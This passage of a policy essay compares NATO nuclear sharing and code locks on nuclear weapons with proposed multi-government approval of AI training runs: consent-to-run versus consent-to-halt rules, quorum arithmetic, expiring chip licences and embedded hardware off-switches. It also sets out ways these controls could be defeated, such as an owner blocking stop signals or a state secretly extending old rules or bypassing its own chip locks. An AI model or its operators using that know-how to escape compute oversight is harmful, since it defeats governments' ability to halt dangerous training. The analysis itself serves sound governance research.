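The American half of the dual-key arrangement had been weaker because it depended on the few Americans stationed beside each weapon. With a locked weapon, the United States can now block its use simply by withholding the code, just as Britain could block a launch at the Thor sites by refusing to take part.

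The host state's veto stayed the same, because its pilots can still refuse to fly. But the lock gives the host no say over a bomb that an American aircraft carries from its territory, since Americans control the aircraft, the bomb and the code. The National Security Archive records that the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on Italian soil. A PAL could not have given it that control while Washington alone held the codes.

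Two governments could each have held half of the code, just as two custodians can, and a host with half could then have blocked American crews as well as its own. Wiesner's memorandum placed the code with a higher headquarters or with the American custodian. It did not discuss giving part of the code to an ally, since Congress had asked for the lock to take control back from the allies. A lock on AI chips would be just as one-sided if a single state issued all the codes, however many states had signed the treaty.

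The locks did give the host countries some safety. A locked bomb was of little use to rebel officers in the host's own army, or to a neighbour whose troops overran the base. Those benefits don't depend on who holds the code, so a government can want locks on a rival's weapons too. In 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union. According to Bellovin, Moscow declined because it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", and it continued to divide control of its weapons among the army, the KGB and a political officer.

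## Who must agree under NATO nuclear sharing today

Because only the United States holds the codes, NATO could call American control of the bombs in Europe "absolute" in its May 2026 policy statement. NATO also claims in the statement that the allies keep "political control" of every aspect of its nuclear deterrence at all times. Both claims can be true only if political control is less than the power to stop a weapon. How far it falls short of that power depends largely on whose aircraft would carry the bomb.

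### The bombs and the aircraft

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs on the continent. A few months later, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, gave a figure of about 100. Neither Washington nor NATO publishes the numbers. The 2025 estimate goes base by base:

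| Base | Estimated bombs | Who would fly them | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian pilots | F-16, with the first F-35As due in 2027 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch pilots | F-35A since June 2024 |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German pilots | Tornado, with the first F-35As due in 2027 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian pilots | Tornado, with F-35As to follow |
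| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American pilots | F-16s based there |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American pilots | None based there; aircraft would fly in |

The four bases where the host's own pilots would fly together have between 40 and 60 bombs. Aviano and Incirlik together also have between 40 and 60. Hosts that refused to fly could therefore hold back only about half of the American bombs in Europe.

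NATO said in a 2022 fact sheet that seven allies contribute aircraft to the nuclear mission, but did not name them. The United States and the four host countries with their own nuclear pilots account for five. The other two are probably Greece and Turkey, since their F-16s still have a contingency role, although the bombs have left their national bases.

The bombs are now stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, and a lift raises them when crews need them. At the German base in 1962, they hung under the wings of alert aircraft. Kleine Brogel has 11 of these vaults, each with room for four bombs, though Kristensen and colleagues think most hold one or two. An American munitions squadron at the base controls and maintains the bombs. Taking the bombs off the aircraft gave the Americans back much of the physical control they had lost because of the demand for readiness.

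### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the American agency that builds nuclear weapons announced that the B61-12 bomb was "fully forward deployed". Kristensen and Korda (2026) infer from this in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the older versions have probably been returned to the United States. The B61-12 has a guided tail that makes it more accurate, so it can do the same job with a smaller explosion and less fallout.

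Every host except Turkey is buying the American-built F-35A for the nuclear role. The aircraft makes the host's half of the arrangement more dependent on American parts and software, but the host can still refuse to fly. The F-35A is also expensive to house. Germany's estimated bill for rebuilding Büchel has reached €1.95 billion.

Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy at least 12 F-35As and rejoin the sharing arrangement as a host. It plans to base them at RAF Marham in Norfolk, which still has 24 vaults from the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda expect the mission to begin in the early 2030s. Kristensen et al. (2025) expect the mid-2030s and think the base may need about a decade to become fully operational. The Prime Minister can order Britain's Trident submarines to fire, but would have only a host's veto over the bombs at Marham.

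Experts disagree about whether American nuclear bombs are back in Britain at RAF Lakenheath, a base in Suffolk that the US Air Force uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *UK Seeks to Boost Nuclear Capability*, the base had 33 vaults and 110 bombs in the early 2000s, and the United States removed the last bombs in 2008. In July 2025 two American transport aircraft flew there directly from Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The newsletter writer walberque, in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, is certain that they were carrying B61-12 bombs and thinks Washington deliberately made the flights easy to track. The Federation of American Scientists calls the signs strong but points to budget documents that cast doubt on whether the base was ready. The question seems open to me, because the flights are hard to explain otherwise but it would be odd to deliver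 bombs to unfinished storage. If the bombs are there, the European total is probably nearer 120 than 100.

More European countries may come to host US nuclear weapons. On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington had begun talks with its allies about putting nuclear weapons in additional European states. In *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, walberque dismisses the headline as clickbait and guesses that ministers had merely received a report on possible changes. Later that month the Nuclear Planning Group, the NATO body in which members consult on nuclear policy, issued its first public statement in almost two decades and promised to modernise the alliance's nuclear forces. According to *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява планирането* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that no talks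 on new host states were under way. They described the legal changes in some countries as preparation for moving weapons suddenly in a crisis.

Finland's parliament voted 125 to 61 to lift its ban on nuclear weapons, which will allow them to enter and cross the country for allied defence. In early July Lithuania's parliament passed a bill to remove a constitutional ban, according to Mediafax's *Țările NATO fac planuri de extindere a descurajării nucleare în Europa*. The same report, which draws on the German agency DPA, lists Poland, Finland and Lithuania as possible sites. In a July interview with DPA, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte did not rule out more American weapons in Europe.

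A country that accepts bombs only in a crisis may be in a weaker position than the current hosts. It would have no vaults, no pilots trained for nuclear missions and no practised procedure for refusing. It would also have to settle what its consent covered under the time pressure of the crisis.

### From consultation to takeoff

According to NATO's 2022 fact sheet, a nuclear mission can go ahead only after the Nuclear Planning Group gives "explicit political approval" and the American President and the British Prime Minister authorise it. American personnel would then need the codes, and a pilot would have to take off.

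All NATO members except France, which opts out, sit in the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO decides by consensus, so in principle any member could withhold approval. But the allies' old promise to consult one another applied only if time permitted, and the group holds no codes and controls no bombs. A refusal would therefore stop the President only if he chose to accept it. If he went ahead anyway, he would break a political commitment and badly damage the alliance, but the bombs would still work.

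Allies who disagreed with a nuclear mission could still make it harder by keeping their aircraft at home. Nuclear-armed fighters need escorts and tankers, and other allies now supply many of them. Without these, the Americans would need more time and more of their own aircraft. In October 2025 the annual Steadfast Noon exercise, which practises nuclear strikes without live weapons, involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden sent conventional fighters for the first time.

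The 2022 wording probably means that the Prime Minister authorises British weapons and the President American ones. Read literally, it would let London block the use of American bombs from Belgium, but no lock or custodian would enforce such a veto. NATO does not mention a British veto in its 2026 statement, which praises the "separate centres of decision-making" in Washington, London and Paris because an enemy has to reckon with each of them.

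The President's refusal is final. Even if every ally wanted to use the bombs, none could unlock one.

Once the President has given the order, the codes have to reach the American squadron beside the vault. This is a technical step, not a separate political decision, because the people who send and receive the codes work for him. It can still fail if the communication lines fail. In November 2024 NATO approved an initial $500 million to modernise its nuclear command, control and consultation systems.

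Finally, the host's government has to order its own pilots to fly. If it doesn't, its aircraft stay on the ground, and an American crew couldn't simply take over a Belgian F-16. Like Britain's veto over Thor, this one is physical, but it covers less. A Thor could be fired only from its own launch site, by its British crew. The B61-12 also fits American F-15Es, F-16s, F-35As and B-2 bombers, so the United States could deliver the bomb with one of its own aircraft or use a different weapon.

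| Step | Who can refuse | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member of the Nuclear Planning Group | Registers dissent; may cost the mission escorts, tankers and bases |
| British authorisation | The Prime Minister | Blocks British weapons; probably only dissent over American ones |
| American authorisation | The President | Blocks every American bomb |
| Release of codes | American commanders, by disobeying | Blocks the bomb until someone else sends the code |
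| Takeoff in a host's aircraft | The host's government or its pilot | Blocks that aircraft, but not the bomb |
| Takeoff in an American aircraft | No ally | None, unless the host obstructs the base |

### Consultation under pressure

No one has taken the sequence to its end in a war, so the evidence on consultation comes from planning disputes and exercises.

Host countries have sometimes got what they wanted in nuclear planning. In the late 1960s NATO considered placing atomic demolition munitions (nuclear mines) in the mountain passes of eastern Turkey. When the Nuclear Planning Group met in Ankara, Robert McNamara asked for concrete plans, and the ministers asked NATO's commander in Europe to prepare them. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that the Americans were more eager than the Turks. The Soviet ambassador in Washington told a State Department official that,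 according to his government, the Turks felt they "were being pushed by the Americans".

Some allies argued that commanders needed authority over the mines in advance, since a mine in a mountain pass is useless once the enemy has driven through it. In 1969 William Rogers, the new Secretary of State, wrote that Washington had refused to give commanders advance authority to place or use the mines. Turkey's position had still not changed in the early 1970s, when the United States was waiting for West Germany to decide whether it wanted such weapons. The United States never deployed the mines in Turkey. The allies' hesitation was enough to keep the weapon out, though they had months or years to decide.

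The best-known dispute during a NATO exercise came in early 1989, in WINTEX. Officials and commanders acted out a war from their desks, including the decision to use nuclear weapons. Willy Wimmer, then a junior minister in the West German defence ministry, later said that the script called for nuclear strikes on German soil, in East Germany, and that Chancellor Helmut Kohl pulled the German players out. The story rests on press reports and recollections such as Wimmer's rather than released exercise papers, so the details, especially the list of targets, are uncertain.

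The main point is plausible, because that spring Kohl's government was also resisting American plans to replace the short-range Lance missile, whose warheads would mostly have exploded in one of the two Germanies. But we can't know from an exercise what a President would have done next. Kohl's refusal, if it happened as Wimmer described, removed the German players from the exercise. In a war, the same refusal would have grounded the German aircraft, but NATO would still have had thousands of American weapons that needed no German pilot.

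Governments that objected would have had little time to press their case. Late in the Cold War, American Army planners commonly allowed about 24 hours between a corps commander's request for nuclear weapons and their use. In that time, governments could have telephoned each other, but more than a dozen of them could hardly have agreed on targets while an army advanced towards some of their capitals.

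After the Cold War, NATO lengthened the time allowed to ready the aircraft from minutes to weeks and then, by 2002, to months. It now says only that the aircraft are available "at various levels of readiness". Longer preparation gives the allies more time to object and also makes an objection easier for an enemy to notice.

### American aircraft on a host's soil

Two American F-16 squadrons are based alongside the bombs at Aviano. Italy supplies no crews for them, and its veto at Ghedi doesn't extend to them. It does have sovereignty over the airfield and its airspace, along with whatever promises its largely secret agreements with Washington contain. Britain is in a similar position at Lakenheath, where it can rely on the 1952 promise of a joint decision. Either government could close its airspace or block a runway, but it would have to learn of the strike, decide to obstruct its most powerful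 ally, and act before the aircraft left.

Turkey has more leverage at Incirlik, although its own pilots have no regular nuclear role there. It does not let the United States base fighter-bombers there permanently, so American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or transport aircraft would have to carry them elsewhere. Both options need Turkish airspace and a Turkish runway, which gives Turkey something close to a veto even though it has no key to the bombs.

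The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 showed how this leverage works, and its danger. On the night of the 15th, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Outside experts believed that some 50 American nuclear bombs were at Incirlik. According to widely published accounts, Turkish tankers from the base refuelled F-16s that the plotters were flying. When the coup failed, the authorities closed the airspace around the base, cut off its outside electricity, and arrested its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of taking part. The Americans ran the base on generators for about a week.

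No one is known to have tried to reach the bombs. The code locks would have made a stolen one very hard to use, which was not true of most of the weapons in Turkey during the 1960 coup. But a lock does not stop anyone from holding a bomb hostage. The Americans also could not easily have removed the bombs, because the C-17A is the only transport aircraft authorized to carry them, and for part of the crisis the Turkish government decided whether anything could take off.

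Neither side needed a nuclear key to do any of this, because the host controlled the power supply and the airspace. A government would have the same kind of control over a foreign company's AI data centre on its territory, whatever a treaty said about who kept the codes.

Concern about Incirlik returned in October 2019, when Washington and Ankara fell out over Syria. The National Security Archive wrote that month that there were 50 bombs at the base. New York Times journalist David Sanger reported that officials had reviewed plans for removing them. A few weeks before the dispute, Erdoğan had complained that other states had nuclear weapons while Turkey was not supposed to, saying "This I cannot accept".

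The United States does not seem to have removed all its bombs from the base. American officers responsible for nuclear operations visited in July 2023 to discuss its "surety mission", the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that 20 to 30 bombs are there, compared with 90 in 2000. If this estimate and the one from 2019 are about right, the United States has roughly halved the stock since 2019. But both estimates come from outsiders, and the difference may reflect new evidence rather than the removal of bombs.

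### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone "directly or indirectly", and the non-nuclear states promise not to accept them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are all non-nuclear states under the treaty.

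According to Ivanova (2023), in a paper for the Minsk Dialogue, a Belarusian foreign-policy forum, the United States considers nuclear sharing lawful because American forces keep all the weapons in peacetime, so it transfers nothing. In war, however, a host country's pilot would take off with an unlocked bomb. The American government addressed this when it put the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Senate in 1968, saying that the treaty would no longer be controlling once there had been a decision to go to war.

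NATO also argues that sharing existed before the treaty negotiations began and that the Soviet Union knew about it. According to NATO, the two superpowers carefully worded the treaty so that it would not prohibit sharing, because both thought sharing would keep more European countries from building their own bombs.

Critics answer that the treaty has no exception for war. A member must give three months' notice to leave, which would be an odd requirement if the treaty lapsed automatically when it mattered most. They also argue that the understanding between Washington and Moscow cannot bind the treaty's many other signatories. They say the peacetime practice defeats the treaty's purpose even if it follows the wording, because pilots from countries without nuclear weapons train to drop nuclear bombs from aircraft their governments bought partly for that job.

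The American case seems to me strong for peacetime and weak for war. In peacetime, the bombs are locked in vaults that American troops control, so they are not in Belgian hands in any ordinary sense. In war, a bomb on a Belgian aircraft flying to its target would be in Belgian hands. Moscow's past acceptance of the arrangement counts for something in interpreting a treaty that Washington and Moscow largely drafted, but it doesn't make up for the clause missing from the treaty.

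Russia now calls NATO's nuclear missions a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has copied much of the arrangement. It has given Belarus Iskander missile launchers that can fire nuclear warheads, equipped Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs, and helped build what looks like a warhead storage site near Asipovichy. Russia is thought to keep control of any warheads, and as of January 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence that it had sent any. Copying the arrangement weakens Russia's complaint, but not those of states that object to both.

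The treaty also limits how much control the United States can share. Washington has to insist that its control is absolute to comply with the treaty, but it also has to tell its allies that they share in the decision so that hosting seems worthwhile. A stronger host veto would ease that conflict. A host with half of a bomb's code could block the bomb's use but could not use it alone, which is much easier to reconcile with a ban on transferring control than handing a live weapon to the host's pilot.

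## Agreement to run or agreement to halt

Governments that shared the code to an AI data centre would have to decide what the code did. Sastry and colleagues, who cite the code locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent, describe a "start switch" that several parties hold together. The chips would process a large job only after every party had signed it. This works like the dual key, because any party can prevent training by doing nothing, just as Britain and the United States could each prevent a Thor launch. The rule is consent to run, meaning that training may continue only while every keyholder approves.

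Under consent to halt, the opposite rule, training stops only if every keyholder agrees, so any one of them can keep it going. The two rules are easy to confuse because both need governments to act together and a treaty could call either one "joint consent". A negotiator who copied the Thor launch panel and relabeled it "stop" would end up with consent to halt.

Governments did not have to choose between these rules for nuclear weapons, because none wanted missiles that would launch unless two governments objected. The choice is harder for AI because most training runs are presumably harmless and stopping them has drawbacks.

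### Two kinds of mistake

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the general form of this problem, using a model in which two people screen projects and each sometimes approves a bad project or rejects a good one. In a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals, while in a polyarchy it needs only one. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. If the project is a training run, requiring both parties' consent to run it creates a hierarchy, while requiring both parties' consent to halt it creates a polyarchy, because either party's approval keeps the run going.

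Suppose each of two parties recognises a dangerous run with probability 0.8 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how well governments would do. Suppose also that the parties judge independently, so one party's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

Under consent to run, a dangerous run continues only if both parties miss the danger. The chance of that is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the rule stops 96% of dangerous runs. Both parties approve a safe run 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the rule also stops 19% of safe runs. Under consent to halt, a run stops only if both parties object, which happens for 64% of dangerous runs (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

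One government acting alone would stop 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Compared with that, each joint rule reduces one kind of mistake, either missing dangerous runs or stopping safe ones, but increases the other.

If 100 runs in 10,000 were dangerous, consent to run would stop 96 of them along with 1,881 safe runs, so about 95% of the stops would be mistakes. Companies and their governments would probably lose patience with so many mistaken stops, even if the switch was working as designed. Consent to halt would stop 64 dangerous runs and 99 safe ones.

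Whether so many false alarms are worth it depends partly on how much harm a dangerous run would do. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two rules give different results only when the parties disagree. In the example, they disagree about 32% of dangerous runs and 18% of safe ones. If one run in 100 is dangerous, consent to run is the better rule when a dangerous run does at least 56 times as much harm as a safe run does good. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the harm must be about 560 times the good.

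People who think a dangerous run could kill everyone will find that condition easy to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty on that assumption. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and they think setting them too high would be disastrous. Someone who expects a serious accident but not a catastrophe could reasonably prefer a rule that requires agreement to halt. Much of the disagreement over which rule to adopt is therefore about how likely and how large the harm is.

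A mistaken stop is also easier to undo than a mistaken run. A halted run could resume from its saved weights, with some time lost and chips left idle, but the harm from a dangerous model might be permanent. This favours requiring agreement to run, unless a rival who isn't bound by the rule uses the delay to get ahead.

### Quorums

With more than two keyholders, rules between these extremes are possible. A quorum is the number of keyholders whose approval is enough. The table uses the same invented probabilities for five keyholders. The last column applies the logic of Sah and Stiglitz and assumes that one run in 100 is dangerous.

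| Approvals a run needs | Objections that stop it | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Best rule if a dangerous run's harm, as a multiple of a safe run's benefit, is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99.97% | 41% | Above about 5,100 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 8% | About 140 to 5,100 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 94% | 0.9% | About 4 to 140 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 74% | 0.05% | About 0.1 to 4 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 33% | 0.001% | Below about 0.1 |

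A majority vote of five keyholders stops dangerous runs nearly as well as requiring two parties to agree to run, and it lets safe runs continue slightly more often than requiring two parties to agree to halt. The improvement comes from having five judgements instead of two. Requiring all five to approve a run would lose much of that advantage, because two in five safe runs would stop.

Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) shows that a bare majority is the best quorum when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. The quorum should be higher if bad projects outweigh good ones and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The keyholders in the example do miss danger more often than they raise false alarms, so the choice between three and four approvals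 depends on the size of the harm.

More reviewers also cost more and can take longer. Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing one after another causes more delay than reviewing at the same time. If governments review a run one by one while it continues, it could finish before the last of them answers, so a rule that depends on objections would need them all to review it at once.

Repeated reviews can also improve a strict quorum. If two keyholders reviewed a run four times, judged it afresh each time, and stopped it whenever both objected at the same review, they would stop 98% of dangerous runs and 4% of safe ones. That is much better than either rule does with a single review. Under consent to run, four reviews would stop 57% of safe runs at least once. These figures are too optimistic about consent to halt, because a government that missed the danger in March would probably see much the same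 evidence in April and miss it again. A danger that both recognised only at the fourth review would also have had longer to develop.

### The most nervous keyholder decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong when any member of a group can act alone. For example, several well-meaning, unbiased people might each be able to release a dangerous piece of information, and each estimates the value of releasing it with some random error. If anyone releases it, it will be the person with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. In the paper's model, the chance that someone goes ahead with a clearly harmful project reaches about 50% with four people.

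If a halt requires every keyholder's consent, the most optimistic keyholder decides whether a run continues, whereas if the run itself requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group in which any member can block a project will block too many good ones, and they give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out. It probably did so more out of interest than honest error, but the rule would produce too many refusals even if all five permanent members wanted the same thing.

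They advise a member with a veto to imagine that everyone else approves, since the veto matters only in that case. In the two-party example, where one run in 100 is dangerous, a government that objects on its own evidence should think there is a 7.5% chance that the run is dangerous. Once it learns that its partner approved, the chance falls to 1.8%. It should still object if it thinks the harm would be more than 56 times the benefit, but with less confidence.

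Governments may not reason this way about a rival's judgement. A simpler remedy is a majority vote, which does almost as well as perfect knowledge in the paper's simulation with five agents. But a majority can be wrong about a danger that only one member has seen. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied the consensus. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. A keyholder with better information than the others would be in a similar position. Sharing its evidence would help, although intelligence agencies might not allow it.

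### Shared mistakes and private interests

All these figures depend on independent judgement, which is the least realistic assumption in the example. Keyholders would probably read the same safety tests, many of them from the company that wanted to train the model. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists discussion, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes are correlated, and warns that adding voters helps little when they are. But *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which compares mathematical models of voters who influence each other, cites work by Kaniovski in which correlation can make a group more or less accurate, depending on how competent the voters are.

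In the second row of the next table, the keyholders share one judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. In the last two rows, they again judge independently, except for one government that has already made up its mind. Each cell gives the share of dangerous runs stopped, then the share of safe runs stopped.

| | Two parties, consent to run | Two parties, consent to halt | Five parties, three must object |
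|---|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 96% / 19% | 64% / 1% | 94% / 0.9% |
| All share one judgement half the time | 88% / 14.5% | 72% / 5.5% | 87% / 5.4% |
| One party never objects | 80% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 82% / 0.4% |
| One party always objects | 100% / 100% | 80% / 10% | 97% / 5% |

Shared mistakes make the results of the two-party rules more alike, and if the parties always made the same mistakes, the results would be identical. Five keyholders lose much of their advantage, and they stop about six times as many safe runs. Separate teams of inspectors, with their own tests and access to the model, would therefore help more than extra keyholders signing the same report.

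Private interests do more damage to the case for consent to halt. Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes that everyone in the organisation has the same goal, and they acknowledge that it leaves out incentives. In an AI agreement, the government whose company is conducting a training run would be the least likely to object to it. Under consent to halt, that government could keep the run going by refusing to halt it, so the switch would stop only runs that their owners already wanted to stop. This is a decisive objection to consent to halt between two rivals, however well the rule avoids stopping safe runs.

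Requiring consent to run has the opposite weakness, because a government that has fallen behind could object to every run by the leader and call it caution. If the leader did the same in return, frontier training would stop on both sides. Supporters of a moratorium might welcome that result, but a government that expected it would be unlikely to sign.

If a majority of the five members decides, one stubborn member cannot stop a run or keep one going alone, but three allies could stop any run they disliked and protect any run of their own.

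### When a keyholder doesn't answer

If all five governments vote, requiring three approvals for a run stops it in the same cases as letting three objections stop it. If two governments approve, two object and the fifth says nothing, the first rule stops the run and the second lets it continue, because silence counts as an objection only under the first.

A keyholder's silence also affects the two-party rules. If each keyholder failed to answer one time in 20, consent to run would stop 27% of safe runs, up from 19%. Consent to halt, if it required both keyholders to send an objection, would stop 58% of dangerous runs, down from 64%.

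An order to stop can also fail because someone intercepts it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports on a proposed security processor for AI chips, points out that the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block any stop signal. The reports therefore rely on a licence, a signed and expiring permission without which a locked chip stops computing, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection.

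An expiring licence makes the default state safe, but it doesn't settle who has to agree. The same report describes licences that need signatures from every government in a group, from a majority, or from any one of them. If all must sign, the governments have to agree to run the chips. If one signature is enough, they have to agree to halt them, because a chip stops only when every government refuses to sign.

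A safe default state is also more disruptive for AI than it was for missiles. Britain and America wanted a Thor to stay in its shelter almost every day it was in service, but a deadlock over licences would shut down working data centres. The government that could best tolerate the shutdown would have more bargaining power in any negotiation, including those unrelated to safety.

### Approval rules for locked chips

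Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report in the series, work through these problems in more detail. They assume that the processor in each chip enforces a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and they ask who should be able to change them. Their basic arrangement has three parts:

- **Changes need consensus.** A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new version of the rules.
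- **Rules expire.** Each version lasts for a fixed time, for example three months. After that the chip locks down unless its owner has installed a newer version.
- **A majority can extend them.** If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can prolong the old one.

Consensus here mostly works as consent to halt, despite its resemblance to the dual key. If the current rules allow a kind of training and new evidence suggests that it is dangerous, every approver has to agree before the chips will block it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver would dominate the system, and that a larger group would probably include a more risk-tolerant one. They accept this because consensus makes it hard for any group to use the rules for its own political ends.

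Expiry has the opposite effect. With five approvers, any one could block a new restriction, but three could shut down all the chips by refusing to extend the old rules. A worried majority could therefore press a reluctant government to accept the restriction. The threat would be credible only if the majority were prepared to shut down their own chips too.

Why not let a single approver extend the rules? That would prevent anyone from holding the system hostage, but it would also make cheating easy. An approver could sign a strict new version in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres, whose chips would have no way of knowing about the new version. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies:

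- They could require more signatures for an extension. With only three approvers, though, two could then collude against the third.
- The chips could report which version they were running and be unable to go back to an older one. A government could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and send them to a secret site.
- The approvers' signing keys could sit inside the same kind of secure processor, which would number each signature and refuse to issue conflicting ones. The details need more research.

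Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing the approvers with a vote, in which a new version needs *k* votes out of *n* and some states have more votes than others. A major state would want enough votes to block a change by itself. That takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than they say. If three votes out of five are enough to approve a version, a state with two can't stop the other three. If a state couldn't block changes, the others could agree to slow down a type of chip that it mainly used. Major states would therefore probably bargain their way back to a veto. Smaller states might get a say by acting together as one approver.

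### A fallback that nobody can switch off

A baseline ruleset is a simple, restrictive set of rules that a chip returns to when its licence or its full rules expire. It could always allow small groups of chips to compute freely, along with particular jobs that the authorities had already approved, such as running a model they considered safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar fallback that would slow the chip down but that nobody could revoke.

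With a fallback, a deadlock would interrupt frontier training but leave much existing AI use unaffected. Disagreement would therefore do less harm, and states would gain less by causing it. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they still kept something after losing a vote.

A permanent right is hard to correct. Engineers could not reliably fix a loophole in the baseline rules afterwards, and a model that looked safe when the authorities approved it might turn out to be dangerous years later. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the technology probably couldn't include a baseline.

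Their report also describes a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. After a serious accident, for instance, governments might ban all large training jobs and then permit them one type at a time. Consensus would then work the way the dual key did, because each type would stay banned until every approver agreed to permit it. The same voting rule can thus protect the most cautious government or the most reckless one, depending on how strict the rules are at the start. One weakness of the ratchet is that better algorithms could eventually make even the small permitted runs dangerous, and nobody could tighten the limit.

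### Should any government have a veto?

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI governance needs binding veto power because voluntary guidelines don't restrain people who are determined to go ahead. It draws on controls over nuclear materials, the boards that review research on people, and export controls. These regimes block particular decisions, such as enriching uranium or starting a study, without restricting the underlying knowledge. The comparison supports a binding veto, but it is weaker support for giving each of several rivals one, because a research ethics board isn't competing with the scientists whose study it blocks.

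Aarne and Petrie offer a more direct defence. Because advanced AI might affect everyone's survival, there is a case for requiring every major power's consent to develop it. They think this could work best if governments could separate the chips used for research from those used to run existing models. A veto would then apply to new development, while chips running existing models would keep working under baseline rules.

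Sastry and colleagues warn, however, that although a veto stops one actor from taking a reckless step, it also gives each holder great power over technical progress. They cite cases in which too many vetoes blocked even the goals they were meant to serve. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, which could expose commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into cryptographic proofs that would confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest.

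The most serious danger is that one government might secretly defeat the locks on its own chips. If renewal needed every signature, it could then refuse to renew everyone else's licences and go on training alone. Majority extension would prevent this, because the others could renew without it. But Aarne and Petrie warn that the cheating government could still veto any change to the rules binding its rivals, and that even the possibility of this might keep major states from joining.

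On balance, a veto is easiest to defend over starting a very large training run, because a mistaken refusal causes delay while a mistaken approval could be irreversible. It is much harder to defend over new safety restrictions, because the government least willing to stop could block them. An agreement could reasonably require every keyholder's approval for the largest runs but let a majority tighten the rules. Major powers would probably resist majority voting on restrictions, since each would lose the power to block rules the others wanted.

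## Locking AI chips so that training needs several approvals

If an agreement required several governments to approve the largest training runs, the chips could enforce it. The simplest version is the shared start switch that Sastry and colleagues sketched in 2024. It would use a multi-signature protocol, a cryptographic way to confirm that several parties have approved the same message. Each party would sign with its own private key, and the chips would need only the matching public keys to check the signatures. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the private keys. The switch could also cover large inference jobs.

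Sastry and colleagues discuss locking AI chips so that training needs several approvals, but they call the idea highly speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a code lock on nuclear weapons. The two custodians who each knew half of a code answered to the same government, so the precedent doesn't show whether two governments can share a lock.

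A start switch also gives the approvers control only once, before training begins. If a danger appeared in the sixth week of a three-month run, the signatures from the first day would still be valid. The approvers could stop a run partway through only if the chips required an approval that expires.

### An off switch in thousands of pieces

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes such a lock. He scatters thousands of small "security blocks" among a chip's ordinary circuits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, calls it the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. Each block performs some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

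1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it does no work.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a challenge or nonce, and sends it to whoever issues licences, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs that number with its private key and sends the result back. This is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
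5. Every operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

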